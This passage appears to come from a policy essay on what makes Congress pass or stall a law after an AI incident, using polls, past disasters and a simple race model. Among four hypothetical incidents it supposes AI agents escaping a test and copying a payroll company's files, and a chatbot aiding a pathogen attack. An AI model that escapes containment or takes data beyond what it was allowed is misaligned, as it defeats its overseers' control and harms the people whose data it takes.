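Finally, opponents can single out one company and say that its competitors are safe. This was harder in 2026 because Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed their own intrusions. Companies can also avoid blame by describing a failure as a sign of technical progress. According to Lawfare, OpenAI attributed the break-in to extraordinarily capable models, not to negligence. That account could support regulation of all powerful models, but it draws attention away from ordinary precautions that a regulator could require now.

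### Whether legislators agree on a remedy

A remedy associated with one party, as gun control is, can stall even when everyone agrees on what happened. AI is not yet clearly associated with either party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling it. Two polls of voters in September had opposite results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic one a week later. Voters probably have not settled on a view, so a bipartisan law is still possible, but either party could also claim the issue.

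A dispute over whether federal law should preempt state law gives people who want regulation a reason to oppose a particular bill, as it did with self-driving cars. The FRONTIER Act would revive this dispute after almost any serious incident.

Without an agreed draft bill, public attention may fade while legislators write one. Congress has several rival drafts on AI, and voters also disagree. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten wanted a careful approach, but they did not agree on who should regulate (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes going beyond drafting and getting officials to agree in advance that a particular event would be a tipping point for action. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, but breaking it would embarrass them.

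### Substitutes, elections and rivals

A quick voluntary program can reduce demand for a law, even among people who wanted one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials became less likely to seek strict regulation after learning about fairly modest environmental programs by companies. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, so the White House accord of September 2026 might reassure people less than it would have if Amazon and Microsoft had signed it.

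Voluntary action can also strengthen public support for regulation rather than weaken it. In two studies, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announced changes to their practices, public support for requiring those changes could rise, depending on people's politics. One possible explanation is that a company that adopts a practice shows that others can afford it, while an industry-wide program suggests that the problem is under control. The AI accord could either raise or lower support for regulation.

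An approaching election is the weakest predictor of stalemate on this list. Congress passed the *Exxon Valdez* law, Sarbanes-Oxley, the MINER Act and the 2022 gun law in midterm election years, all less than six months before the vote. An election can make legislators eager to show results. It becomes an obstacle when one party would rather campaign on the issue than compromise, or when the vote changes who controls Congress, as it did after Upper Big Branch and the BP spill.

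Fear of foreign rivals has no close parallel in the mining or oil cases. Opponents can admit that AI is dangerous and still argue that a rule would let China get there first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of an AI race to show how a warning can fail for this reason. A simplified version with invented numbers makes the logic easier to follow. Suppose that whoever builds a very powerful AI first gains 100 if it is safe, that the loser gains nothing, and that a disaster would cost each side 500. A country with a 90% chance of building the AI safely can expect

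0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

if it leads. If it lets an equally careful rival lead, it can expect −0.1 × 500 = −50, so leading is better by 90. Now suppose that a warning event convinces both sides that a disaster would cost 1,000.

| Rival's chance of building it safely | Advantage of leading if a disaster costs 500 | Advantage of leading if a disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 − (−50) = 90 | −10 − (−100) = 90 |
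| 80% | 40 − (−100) = 140 | −10 − (−200) = 190 |

Both sides are worse off after the warning, but neither has more reason to stop. A country that considers itself safer than its rival has more reason to race. The paper concludes that a warning would help only if it were severe enough to lead to measures that change the payoffs, such as making developers liable for the harm. The model assumes that somebody will build the AI anyway, which would no longer be true under a binding agreement that stopped both sides. A warning might make such an agreement easier to reach.

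The public seems less worried about China than its leaders are. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The more even split in the Politico poll suggests that answers depend on how pollsters describe the trade-off. But Trump can veto a bill, and he has cited China as a reason not to slow down. That argument is weaker against rules that barely slow development, such as incident reporting.

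### Four hypothetical incidents

Suppose that each of these incidents happens in March 2027:

- AI agents escape a test and copy files from a payroll company. Nobody is hurt.
- A man releases a pathogen that kills 200 people. He had asked a chatbot for help, but its developer says he learned nothing that was not in textbooks.
- A hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose of a drug. A pharmacist who is supposed to check its recommendations approves the dose in four seconds.
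- During a heat wave, an AI system that schedules power plants underestimates demand. Old equipment fails, human operators react slowly, and a two-day blackout across several states kills about 60 people.

The ratings below are judgments, and a "yes" means that the feature would make a law less likely.

| Feature | Agent intrusion | Biological attack | Supervised death | Infrastructure failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
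| No identifiable victims | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| A human user or operator to blame | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A cause that only the developer's records can settle | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| One company to single out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A remedy tied to one party | No | No | No | Partly |
| A preemption dispute | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| No agreed draft bill | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
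| A quick voluntary alternative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| An approaching election | No | No | No | No |
| Fear of foreign rivals | Yes | Partly | No | No |

Adding up the answers would be misleading because the features are not equally important. The agent intrusion has the most features that make a stalemate likely, but Congress already has bills that address it. The supervised death has fewer, yet it may be the least likely to produce a federal law, because many people would be satisfied with blaming the pharmacist and the main AI bills concern disasters that kill more than 50.

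The biological attack would probably lead to some kind of law, since 200 deaths would be impossible to ignore. The easiest law to pass might require every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders, a measure that would help whether or not AI had contributed. Rules for AI models would be harder because of the dispute over the chatbot. Suppose experts estimate that the attacker had a 10% chance of succeeding alone and a 30% chance with the chatbot's help. Assuming the chatbot never made a successful attack fail, the probability that it made the difference is

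(30 − 10) ÷ 30 ≈ 67%.

If the attacker's chance of succeeding alone was 20%, the answer falls to 33%. The developer and its critics could read the same chat records and disagree about that chance, which nobody can measure directly.

The infrastructure failure involves several companies, so it would be hard to present as one firm's misconduct. But each company could blame the others, and politicians might go back to arguing about which kinds of power plant are reliable. Regulators can already write binding standards for the power grid, so an agency rule on automated scheduling seems more likely than a statute. Such a rule might be the better remedy, although it would not cover AI in other industries.

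### The change in facts that would help most

Different evidence would help in each case.

| Incident | Likely response | Change in facts that would most help a law |
|---|---|---|
| Agent intrusion | Hearings, letters and new voluntary promises | A similar escape at another company shuts down a hospital and injures patients |
| Biological attack | Controls on synthetic DNA and tougher penalties for misuse | Records show that the attacker had failed at a crucial step until the chatbot solved it |
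| Supervised death | A lawsuit and new hospital guidelines | The same error killed patients whose pharmacists had checked carefully |
| Infrastructure failure | A new grid standard | Investigators find that the lights would have stayed on without the AI system |

A stalemate would probably be easiest to avoid if an independent investigator proved, within a few months, that the same failure had harmed people at more than one company. That would make it hard to blame a single firm or a careless operator, and would give legislators a specific defect to address. A second scandal had this effect before Sarbanes-Oxley was passed, as did a second crash in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. More deaths in a single incident would attract attention but might not change the argument about who was to blame.

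Even with that proof, a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Investigators might never find the proof unless they can demand records, which is a reason to pass a modest reporting law before a disaster. Such a law would also cost companies less than most other proposals, so it should be easier to pass.

### How far to trust the checklist

Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, but there are only about a dozen well-studied disasters. With so few cases, it is easy to find features that seem to explain every result. The ten features were also drawn from those same cases, so their fit is weak evidence that they make a stalemate likely.

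Some cases still don't fit this pattern well. Congress passed a law after the Uvalde shooting even though there was a gunman to blame, the parties were divided over the remedy, and an election was less than six months away. Texas required winter protection for power plants while its politicians were still arguing about wind turbines.

Most of the cases are American, and several features matter mainly because a minority can block a bill in the US Senate. Australia's governments agreed on strict gun laws 12 days after the Port Arthur shooting, even though one man was clearly to blame. A country where a minority can't block bills in this way might respond to the same AI incident much faster. But laws outside the US may be weak too. Of 27 rules on reporting serious incidents in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 19 stated no consequence for failing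 to report.

AI may also differ from the older cases in ways that help reform. Some AI companies are asking for a law, and one faulty model can fail in thousands of places at once, which makes it harder to blame a local operator. Researchers could test the checklist by rating each new AI incident in its first week, publishing the ratings, and then comparing them with the laws in force two and five years later.
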